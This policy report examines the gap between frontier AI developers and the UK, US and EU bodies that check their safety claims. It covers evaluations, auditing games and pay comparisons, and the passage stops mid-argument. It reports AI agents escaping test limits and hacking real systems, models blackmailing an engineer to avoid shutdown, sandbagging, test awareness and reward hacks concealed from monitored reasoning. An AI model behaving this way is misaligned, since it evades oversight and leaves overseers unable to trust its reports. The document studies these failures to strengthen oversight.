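# The technical expertise gap between AI regulators and frontier developers

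## The bodies that check frontier AI and the experts they lack

The technical expertise gap in AI oversight is the difference between the technical judgement a public body needs to check a frontier developer's safety claims and the judgement its own staff can supply. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and employ most of the people who know how to build these models and how they go wrong. A government assessing a model's safety therefore has to check the work of people who usually understand the model better than its own officials do. Three public bodies have taken on much of this checking: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office.

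Legislation alone does not close the gap. A parliament can require every frontier developer to work on making its models behave as intended, but someone in government must be able to tell good work from poor work, and a company that has done little can still write at length about it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), drew a comparison with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. He said that Parliament's first laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Inspecting AI is probably harder, because a factory inspector could see a child at a machine, whereas a badly trained model can look much the same to a visitor as a well trained one.

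### What there is to judge

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make an AI model pursue the goals its developers intend, and to check that it does. The AI Security Institute describes its alignment research as the study of how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to make them more reliable. It treats "control" as a separate subject, which covers how people can oversee a system that is already somewhat misaligned.

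An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might count how many break-in tasks a model completes on a practice network, or check whether it cheats when cheating is easy. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions. Some agents went outside the test and reached real systems, though AISI identified no real-world harm.

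In a safety report, a developer argues that a model's risks are acceptable and gives evidence, much of it from evaluations. The person who judges the report for a public body, here called a reviewer, has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which is harder than checking that the report is complete. For instance, a low score on a dangerous task could mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers gave the model too little time.

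In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to Narayan, a government minister, to ask what confidence the government had that developers were running sufficiently robust safety evaluations before release. The House of Commons published her letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Answering her question requires people who can read an evaluation and find what is wrong with it, because the developers' own assurances are not enough.

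In older industries, reviewers can rely on a settled standard. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), draws the contrast with cars, which US government researchers crash into walls with dummies inside, analysing the data to set national standards. No comparable standard exists for alignment. AISI told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter he cited to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". AISI added, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Reviewers cannot just confirm that a developer used the approved method if the state's own specialists do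 not know which methods will keep working. They have to judge each safety report afresh, so the quality of the check depends heavily on who does it.

### Three public bodies and their powers

AISI is the oldest of the three. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023, and the government established it as an institute after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The OECD calls it the first government-backed AI safety body and the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan and elsewhere. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute, according to a note added to its *Our fourth progress report*. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, explained the change to Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the institute dealt with serious risks with security implications,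 such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and did not rule on free speech or bias. He also allowed for risks that come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them, a category that includes alignment.

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham's new government divided up that department's functions. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, published on 22 July, placed AISI in the Cabinet Office. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, a minister told the Lords more specifically that AISI would belong to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. AISI's website still names the old department.

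None of these moves gave AISI legal powers over developers. It tests models before and after release because the companies agree to it. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the cross-party MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

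Ministers have taken different positions on whether to change this. Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the detail left to later regulations. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, went much further in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would give ministers very wide discretion to inspect AI companies, require tests and punish refusal, wherever the company is based. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government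 resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that a British law passed alone could cut the country off from technology that other countries develop.

The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report uses CAISI for all three periods. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director and serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The president's AI Action Plan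 gave it seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations and the development of voluntary standards.

Leading companies submit their models to CAISI voluntarily before release, so its position towards developers is similar to AISI's. Its position within government is less settled. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISI had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, in addition to its formal line of reporting. Critics in that story feared that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In September, Trump had asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported on 8 November that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

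The European Commission created the AI Office within its digital policy department by a decision of January 2024. The Office's central task is to enforce the part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, that deals with general-purpose models. The enforcement powers formally belong to the Commission. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists them as evaluating models, requesting information and measures from model providers, and applying sanctions. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the enforcement powers started only on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to a model for an evaluation, including its source code, and can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

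Only the AI Office is a regulator in the strict sense of a body that can enforce legal requirements and penalise those who break them, though people often call all three bodies regulators. AISI and CAISI need expertise to persuade developers, who can ignore findings that teach them nothing, or lose interest in letting the two bodies test at all. The AI Office can compel developers, but it needs expertise because a developer can contest a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, where a decision based on a misread evaluation would be hard to defend.

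### People, access and computing power

The complaint that governments cannot check frontier AI covers three separate shortages: skilled people, access and computing power. Evaluators need access to models, ideally before release and without the usual safeguards, and to internal records such as training logs and unpublished test results. They need computing power because testing an agent properly means running it through long tasks many times. The AI Security Institute separately lists all three among its assets, with more than a hundred technical staff, access to leading models before release, and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers.

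Regulators may lack computer time, experts or access to developers' records, and these problems call for different remedies. A legislature can order a developer to open its records, and a finance ministry can pay for computer time. Neither step supplies people who can judge alignment work. Such people are few, have other offers and may not want the job. The expertise gap is this shortage of people, and it can persist after a government has dealt with the other two problems.

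Some British critics are more concerned about regulatory powers than about expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, argued in July 2026 that the UK needs a dedicated regulator able to compel access for testing and to set conditions for release. *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026) summarises the institute's view that AISI already has world-class technical capacity but lacks a connection to regulatory action. The Commons business committee's list of ten gaps in the UK framework similarly includes access to models and independent verification of safety claims, but not a shortage of skilled staff.

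The argument for putting powers first is reasonable for AISI as it stood in 2026, but it assumes a skilled staff. The same committee credited AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and "its access to talent", and urged the government to protect both. It also warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. The argument is strongest where a capable team already exists and seems likely to stay, and weaker where a body gets its powers before it has the people to use them. Skilled reviewers also need more than the public version of a model, because with that alone they can test only what any customer could.

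AISI's July cyber tests show why access is of little use without people who can interpret the results. Each test produces a long log of the commands an agent issued and the replies it received, and nothing in the log marks a command as out of bounds. To count 19 unsanctioned actions, someone had to know what each test permitted, recognise when an agent had gone beyond it, and work out what the agent had reached and whether it did any damage there. An office without such people could receive all 122 logs and the source code of both models and still have no finding to put to the developer, and if the developer said that the agents had behaved acceptably, the office would have to take its word.

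## What a reviewer must know to judge alignment work

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over a model. A reviewer judges whether the evidence supports Google's conclusions mostly by asking how each number was produced.

Safety reports of this kind usually make a few large claims and support each with tests. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims, among other things, that the company's models are weak at deception on complex tasks and have no consistent dangerous goals. It supports the claim about deception with three capability tests, and the claim about goals with monitoring and an alignment audit, which is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. A reviewer can assess such evidence by asking five questions.

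| Question | Skill | What the reviewer has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? | Hands-on experience of prompting, equipping and training models | The test set-up, and ideally a copy of the model that the reviewer can train |
| Could the model recognise the test? | Experiment design, and practice in reading models' written reasoning | Complete transcripts |
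| Did the model's training include cases like the test? | Knowledge of how developers put together training data and rewards | Training records, and results on unrelated tests |
| Are the samples large enough? | Statistics | Results run by run, not only averages |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Knowledge of how models go wrong, and the ability to take an argument apart | All of the above, plus results that the developer left out |

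A team can divide the technical checks among its members, but whoever judges the conclusion has to understand every check well enough to notice when one result undermines another.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Specialists call this effort elicitation, and it can include better prompts, more time, extra tools or some additional training on the task. Anthropic's risk report includes the caveat "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities" under its deception tests. An experienced tester would ask how much the scores rose each time Anthropic improved the set-up. If they were still rising when testing stopped, the model can probably do more than its scores indicate. A novice could dismiss the caveat as boilerplate or conclude that it invalidates the whole report.

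The problem is harder when a model performs below its ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI built such models and tried to recover their true scores (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every one. The same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate either way. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes, however, that outside testers do not always get the access needed to train a model, and that the method may not work for open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily write down a perfect answer.

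### Tests that a model can recognise

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that frontier models can often detect that they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its test results make it look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was in a test.

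However, a model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews an earlier study of 25 models, only five of which showed a gap above 1 per cent between their compliance with requests when they appeared to be under observation and when they did not. Another study it reviews found that a model's stated awareness of a test had limited effect on its behaviour. A reviewer who threw out every result in which the model mentioned a test would therefore discard a lot of sound evidence.

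The more useful check is whether the developer ran the same request in an obviously artificial version and in one that resembles ordinary use, and whether the model's behaviour changed. Setting up that comparison takes some skill, because the two versions must differ only in realism. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but it may help less over time. OpenAI has described an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people grade or oversee it, and cautions that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes as training continues.

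### Training on the test

Anthropic found that AI models placed in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes took badly misaligned actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. The most obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model always avoided the unethical option. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22 per cent to 15 per cent, a surprisingly small change given how closely the training resembled the tests. When the training answers also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

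A safety report could truthfully present this as a fall from 22 per cent to 1. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training the model to behave well in test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in automated audits, which put it in situations unlike the training cases. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, shows the same pattern. It had trained on dilemmas of this sort and its blackmail rate was close to zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

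Kutasov and colleagues found a different kind of training that did carry over. They trained the model to advise a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the model had no decision of its own to make. This training set was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like dilemmas, but it produced the same improvement on the dilemma tests. The resulting model also did best on the separate audit.

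A score near zero on the dilemma tests can come from a narrow fix or a broad improvement, and a reviewer can't tell which from the score alone. The reviewer also has to find out what the developer trained the model on and how the model did on tests that didn't resemble the training. It takes some knowledge of training to see why these facts matter more than the score, and to judge whether a test the developer calls "unrelated" really is.

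### Counting the runs

If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs of a test, its true misbehaviour rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if the developer's safety report gives the rate as zero. If the runs are independent and the chance of misbehaviour in each is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the upper limit, which is roughly 3/*n*. It takes about 300 clean runs to bring that limit down to 1 per cent, and a model that misbehaved at that rate would still do so about 10,000 times in a million tasks.

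Larger samples do not make up for a bad comparison. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) examines how far the results of AI auditors depend on the material they start with, and reports how realistic the auditors' test scenarios were. In 20 runs where the auditor was GPT-5.6 and had a real codebase to work from, the average realism score was 8.48 (95 per cent interval 8.13 to 8.78). In 20 runs where the auditor was Grok and had no such material, the average was 7.82 (7.58 to 8.03). Because the model and the material both changed, these two results alone cannot show which difference mattered. A reviewer who knows only a little statistics might see that the intervals do not overlap and conclude that the codebase made the scenarios more realistic.

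### A fall of 61 per cent

Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon provides a good exercise in judging whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced this work in October, and the full report published alongside it includes a short analysis of a training run that went wrong. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the passage, which concerns reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. Google studied a small run, not part of any production model, in which the grading process had access to the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on what the model wrote there.

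During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Signs of hacking in its actual solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Anyone shown only the first figure would think that the training had worked.

A reviewer has to keep the three numbers separate because they measure different things. The 61 per cent is a count of words. The rise from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent is in the share of hacks that were silent, not the share of all tasks, and it can occur even while the total number of hacks falls. Only Google's 26 per cent bears on whether hacking became more common. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start of the run, about 11 of them silent and 89 mentioned. If hacks increased at the same rate as the features associated with hacking, there were 126 by the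 end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the features are not confirmed hacks, but it suggests that the 61 per cent was a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

A careful reviewer would also ask whether the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Google compared the run with a similar one in which it hid the reasoning from the grading process, and the hacking-related words stayed about as frequent throughout that second run. This supports Google's explanation, but it is a single comparison between small runs.

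Google reported the failure itself and gave all the figures. A less candid developer could have published only the 61 per cent figure without saying anything false. To catch the omission, a reviewer would need to know that hacking is visible in the solutions whether or not the model mentions it, and to ask for a count based on the solutions.

### Skill and access in auditing games

Researchers can test how well auditors find problems by planting one in a model and seeing who discovers it. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then gave the model to four teams of researchers who did not know the goal. Three of the four found it. That was an encouraging result for auditing, but four teams are too few to show whether the other team failed because it had less skill, less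 access or less luck.

Some of the evidence on access comes from the same challenge. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that repeated the hunt for the hidden goal. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Two kinds of tool were key to success, one for inspecting the model's internal workings and one for searching its training data. A public body that can only chat with a model cannot use either kind.

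AISI's sandbagging game gives a more direct comparison, because the people stayed the same while their access grew. One AISI team prepared five models, two of which underperformed in tests, and a second team of three or four specialists had to identify them. In the first phase, the specialists had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, but had not been told their earlier results. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

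With wider access, the same people found something they had overlooked, although they also had more time. Their judgements were still not reliable. Someone tossing a coin for each model would score two out of five or worse half the time. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

The best evidence for the effect of skill is a blind audit at Anthropic in which access stayed the same and the judge changed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored them and wrote a summary of each model. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher, who does the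 same job in Anthropic's real audits, then reviewed the reports and the most suspicious transcripts and sorted all five models correctly within two hours.

Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but it was not visible in the averages because all five models often behaved erratically. A reviewer who reads only the summary tables of a safety report could miss sabotage in the same way. The test was fairly easy, however, because nobody had trained these models to conceal what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtler sabotage to be much harder to find.

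*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how much better tools help an auditor of fixed ability. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had the same AI investigator examine each one 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent, while a tool meant to push the models towards honesty lowered it to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced good evidence when used alone but did not improve the investigator's results, because it used them too rarely, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

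Each set of tools had 896 runs, but these were far from 896 independent cases because the 56 models shared only 14 hidden behaviours. Researchers also planted the problems in all of these games. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes it is unclear whether results from such games carry over to behaviour that arises naturally in training.

The games suggest that access limits what an auditor can find, and that skill determines how much of that the auditor finds. None of them compared expert human reviewers with novices who had the same access, the comparison a government would most want. Part of the difficulty, according to Anthropic, is that auditors vary in skill and recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. The shortage of experts therefore also makes it hard to measure how much expertise improves an audit.

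### What reviewer error does to a rule

Reviewers' mistakes let individual models through and also change developers' incentives. Suppose a rule requires a company to get a reviewer's approval, which is worth *V* to the company, and good alignment work costs *C* more than poor work. The reviewer wrongly rejects good work with probability *a* and wrongly accepts poor work with probability *b*.

A company that does good work wins approval with probability 1 − *a*, so it can expect (1 − *a*)*V* − *C*. A company that does poor work can expect *bV*. Good work pays only if

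(1 − *a*)*V* − *C* > *bV*, which is the same as (1 − *a* − *b*)*V* > *C*.

The term 1 − *a* − *b* is good work's chance of approval minus poor work's, so it measures how well the reviewer tells the two apart. The following example compares an expert with a novice, using *V* = 100, *C* = 40 and invented error rates.

| Reviewer | *a* | *b* | (1 − *a* − *b*)*V* | Expected gain from good work | Expected gain from poor work |
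|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.1 | 0.2 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Novice | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

When an expert reviews the work, a developer is 30 better off doing good work than poor work. When a novice reviews it under the same law, with the same reward for approval, the developer is 20 better off doing poor work. The novice approves good work 70 per cent of the time and poor work 50 per cent of the time, but that difference is too small to cover the extra cost of good work.

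A legislature could respond by making approval worth more, for instance by closing a larger market to companies without it. Good work would pay only if *V* exceeded 200 with the novice reviewing, or about 57 with the expert. If *a* + *b* = 1, good and poor work have the same chance of approval, so the left side of the inequality is zero and no value of *V* makes good work pay. If *a* + *b* is greater than 1, the reviewer approves poor work more often than good, and a larger *V* strengthens the incentive to do poor work.

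The reviewer's errors also weaken fines. Suppose every rejected company pays a fine *F*. Good work then brings (1 − *a*)*V* − *aF* − *C* and poor work brings *bV* − (1 − *b*)*F*, so good work is the better choice only if (1 − *a* − *b*)(*V* + *F*) > *C*. The errors shrink the incentive from the fine by the same factor as the incentive from approval. With the novice, the fine would have to be more than 100, which is more than approval is worth. At *a* + *b* = 1 no fine helps, because good and poor work are equally likely to be rejected.

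Telling reviewers to be stricter does not solve the problem either. A reviewer who rejects everything accepts no poor work (*b* = 0) but also rejects all the good work (*a* = 1), so the incentive is gone. Strictness helps only if it lowers *b* by more than it raises *a*, and that depends on whether the reviewer can tell good work from poor. The arithmetic is the same if a contractor or an AI tool does the reviewing.

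The model treats work as either good or poor, although companies can choose anything in between, and it assumes that they care only about the expected gain. It also assumes that a company knows which kind of work it has done, which is doubtful in a field where AISI sees no reliable evidence that today's techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI and CAISI cannot block the release of an AI model, so in their case *V* is only the value to a company of a favorable government assessment.

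Fixed error rates are another simplification. Companies learn what a reviewer looks for, which may raise *b* over time. They may also be able to resubmit rejected work. If a company can do so twice at no cost, and each review errs independently, the novice eventually approves 97 per cent of good work and 88 per cent of poor work, which leaves the company almost no reason to do good work. The expert approves nearly all the good work and 49 per cent of the poor work, so the company still has a reason to do good work, though a much weaker one than before.

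The error rates assumed for the expert may also be too low. In the first phase of AISI's sandbagging game, specialists flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. Taken at face value as error rates, those results give *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a sum well above 1, the point at which approval stops rewarding good work. Five models that colleagues built to be hard to classify are weak evidence of how the same specialists would do with an ordinary safety report. But the results are a reason not to assume that hiring experts is enough by itself to bring *a* + *b* safely below 1.

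## How government pay compares with pay at AI companies

In March 2026 Anthropic was offering alignment researchers in San Francisco a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus shares. The highest salary that Britain's AISI advertised that year was £145,000, or about $196,000, and America's CAISI could not pay a salary above $197,200. On the EU AI Office's scale, a new specialist with ten years' experience earned about €70,000, including an allowance for moving to Brussels. A mid-career researcher's salary at Anthropic could be roughly twice what AISI or CAISI would pay and four times what the AI Office would.

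### AISI's two-part salaries

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hires researchers outside the pay framework for digital and data jobs in the British civil service. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a February 2026 advert for the team that tries to break models' safeguards, lists most offers at £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels. Each salary consists of a base and a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to AISI's *Careers* page. At the top level, it made up £76,230 of the £145,000, leaving a base of less than £70,000.

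AISI also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary towards a pension, but nothing on the rest of the salary. *Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute's September advert for the same team, lists a base of £74,605 at the top level. The contribution on that is £21,613, or 15 per cent of total salary. If AISI applied the rate to the total salary, it would contribute £42,007.

Candidates could easily misjudge the pension contribution, because a figure published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to be based on the full salary. In *Research Scientist, AISI*, from spring 2026, AISI offered a contribution of £24,624 alongside a salary of £85,000, or 28.97 per cent of that salary. At the same rate, the contribution on the £42,495 base would be £12,311. The scheme is also a defined benefit one, so the pension depends on pensionable pay and years of service, and a researcher who stays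 for two or three years earns only a small pension.

Between February and September, AISI raised base salaries at every level by 8 to 12 per cent and cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds, so total pay did not change. The only gain for a researcher at the top level was about £1,700 a year in extra pension contributions.

### CAISI's ceiling

CAISI pays on NIST's own scale, which has five bands for scientists and engineers. In the Washington area in 2026, non-supervisory staff earn $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V (NIST, 2026). CAISI recruits researchers into both bands. According to a NIST advert for a research scientist, band IV applicants need a year of specialised experience and a record of peer-reviewed research, and band V applicants need to have designed and led evaluation research. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a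 CAISI vacancy that closed in February 2026, covered both bands, from $121,785 to $197,200.

The upper figure is the limit on ordinary federal salaries. A NIST division chief in band V and the best-paid researcher under the chief both earn $197,200, so promotion to management would bring that researcher no rise. The limit was $195,200 in 2025. For 2026 the president approved a general increase of 1 per cent and left the extra percentages for expensive areas unchanged, according to the Office of Personnel Management (2026), the US government's personnel agency.

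Bonuses can take an employee past the salary limit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, sets out the rules in its brief *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, using 2025 figures. An agency can add up to 25 per cent of salary in bonuses and $10,000 in awards without special approval, but total pay may not exceed $250,600. Someone on $195,200 who received both in full would reach the total pay limit, which is still almost $100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range. The Office of Personnel Management can lift the limit for posts it classes as critical, and the institute wants it to do so for some AI jobs.

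### The AI Office's monthly scale

The AI Office hires most of its new enforcement staff as contract agents, whose pay follows a scale common to all EU institutions. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists paralegals in function group III and technology specialists in function group IV. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025) gives monthly basic pay from July 2025 as €3,476 to €6,444 in group III and €4,449 to €9,335 in group IV.

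A newcomer to group IV cannot expect the top of that range, because the starting grade depends on years of experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), a guide to the same scale, lists a starting grade of 13 for recruits with less than five years of experience, 14 for those with five to 17 years, on €5,034 a month, and 16 for those with 17 years or more, on €6,445. Scarce skills do not raise the starting grade, so an exceptional alignment researcher with six years of experience starts on the same pay as an average software engineer with 16.

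Allowances and tax treatment improve these figures considerably. Fusion for Energy, another EU body that uses the scale, lists an expatriation allowance of 16 per cent of basic pay, €527 a month for each dependent child, and a household allowance of €241 plus 2 per cent of basic pay in *Remuneration* (2025). Staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. They also contribute 13.1 per cent of basic pay to the pension scheme and 1.7 per cent to health insurance.

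Fusion for Energy calculates net pay for three cities, adjusting each figure for local living costs. Pay in Brussels has no such adjustment. Without that adjustment, a single expatriate at the bottom of group IV receives about €4,220 a month after tax and contributions, or 82 per cent of basic pay and allowance combined. With one child, the figure is about €5,310. Both figures have changed slightly since. The pension contribution rose to 14.1 per cent in July 2026, and *US Flash July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the EU staff union Union Syndicale, predicted a pay rise of more than 3 per cent, backdated to the same month.

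### What Anthropic pays

The San Francisco salary comes from Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which seeks people to run experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models. The London version, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, offers £260,000 to £370,000, almost exactly the same at the exchange rates used here. AISI's main office is also in London, so a researcher could choose either employer without moving.

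Some work at Anthropic pays more than alignment. The company's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026), a London post developing the next generation of language models, had a salary range of £260,000 to £630,000, though that range may cover more senior people.

All of these figures are for salary alone. Anthropic also offers equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, but its adverts don't give its value. Another of its London adverts, for a research engineer on £250,000 to £270,000, mentions possible incentive pay as well. The America First Policy Institute cites median total pay above $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, describes seven-figure packages as easily within reach of technical staff at the top companies. The institute also mentions a reported $1.5 billion offer from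 Meta, but that is a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher would turn down to work in government.

The table compares pay for mid-career and senior researchers, in US dollars rounded to the nearest thousand. It uses exchange rates of $1.35 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro, the approximate rates in autumn 2025.

| Employer | Mid-career salary | Senior salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
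| AISI | 142,000–155,000 (level 5) | 196,000 (level 7) | Pension contribution of 24,000 to 29,000 |
| CAISI | 122,000–187,000 (band IV) | 169,000–197,000 (band V) | Bonuses, within a limit on total pay of 251,000 (2025) |
| AI Office | 83,000 (grade 14, with expatriation allowance) | 106,000 (grade 16, with expatriation allowance) | Family allowances and EU tax in place of national tax |
| Anthropic | From 350,000 | Up to 500,000 | Equity, and possibly incentive pay |

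The table matches levels only approximately. AISI does not tie its levels to years of work, and Anthropic advertises one range for everybody, so the table compares the bottom of that range with mid-career pay and the top with senior pay. Anthropic may also pay more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind for similar work. But the pay gap is too wide for these uncertainties, or the AI Office's tax advantage, to change the overall comparison. Even if half of Anthropic's lowest London alignment salary went to tax, the researcher would keep £130,000 a year, nearly three times the €4,220 a month that the single expatriate in Brussels takes home.

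### Why a regulator might choose less skilled staff

The usual explanation for low public pay is political, since voters dislike high salaries for officials and legislators cap them. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) argue that even a financial regulator free to pay whatever it liked would end up with less skilled people than the banks, because people get satisfaction from public work.

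The model has two kinds of worker, more and less skilled, and each can become a banker or a regulator. Skill is the probability *q* of succeeding at a task, and a worker has the same *q* in either job. A banker succeeds when a project makes money, and a regulator succeeds by establishing whether a banker has misbehaved. Competition for staff leads banks to pay workers everything they earn for the bank, so if a successful project is worth *p*, a banker's average pay is *qp*. Regulatory agencies have a fixed budget and try to carry out as many successful investigations as they can.

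Workers also value things other than pay. Regulating brings a benefit such as pride in public service or useful experience, while banking brings the chance to gain from misconduct. Let *D* be the first benefit minus the second. If *D* is positive, a regulator can hire someone for *qp* − *D*, less than a bank would pay. Its cost for each successful investigation is then

(*qp* − *D*)/*q* = *p* − *D*/*q*.

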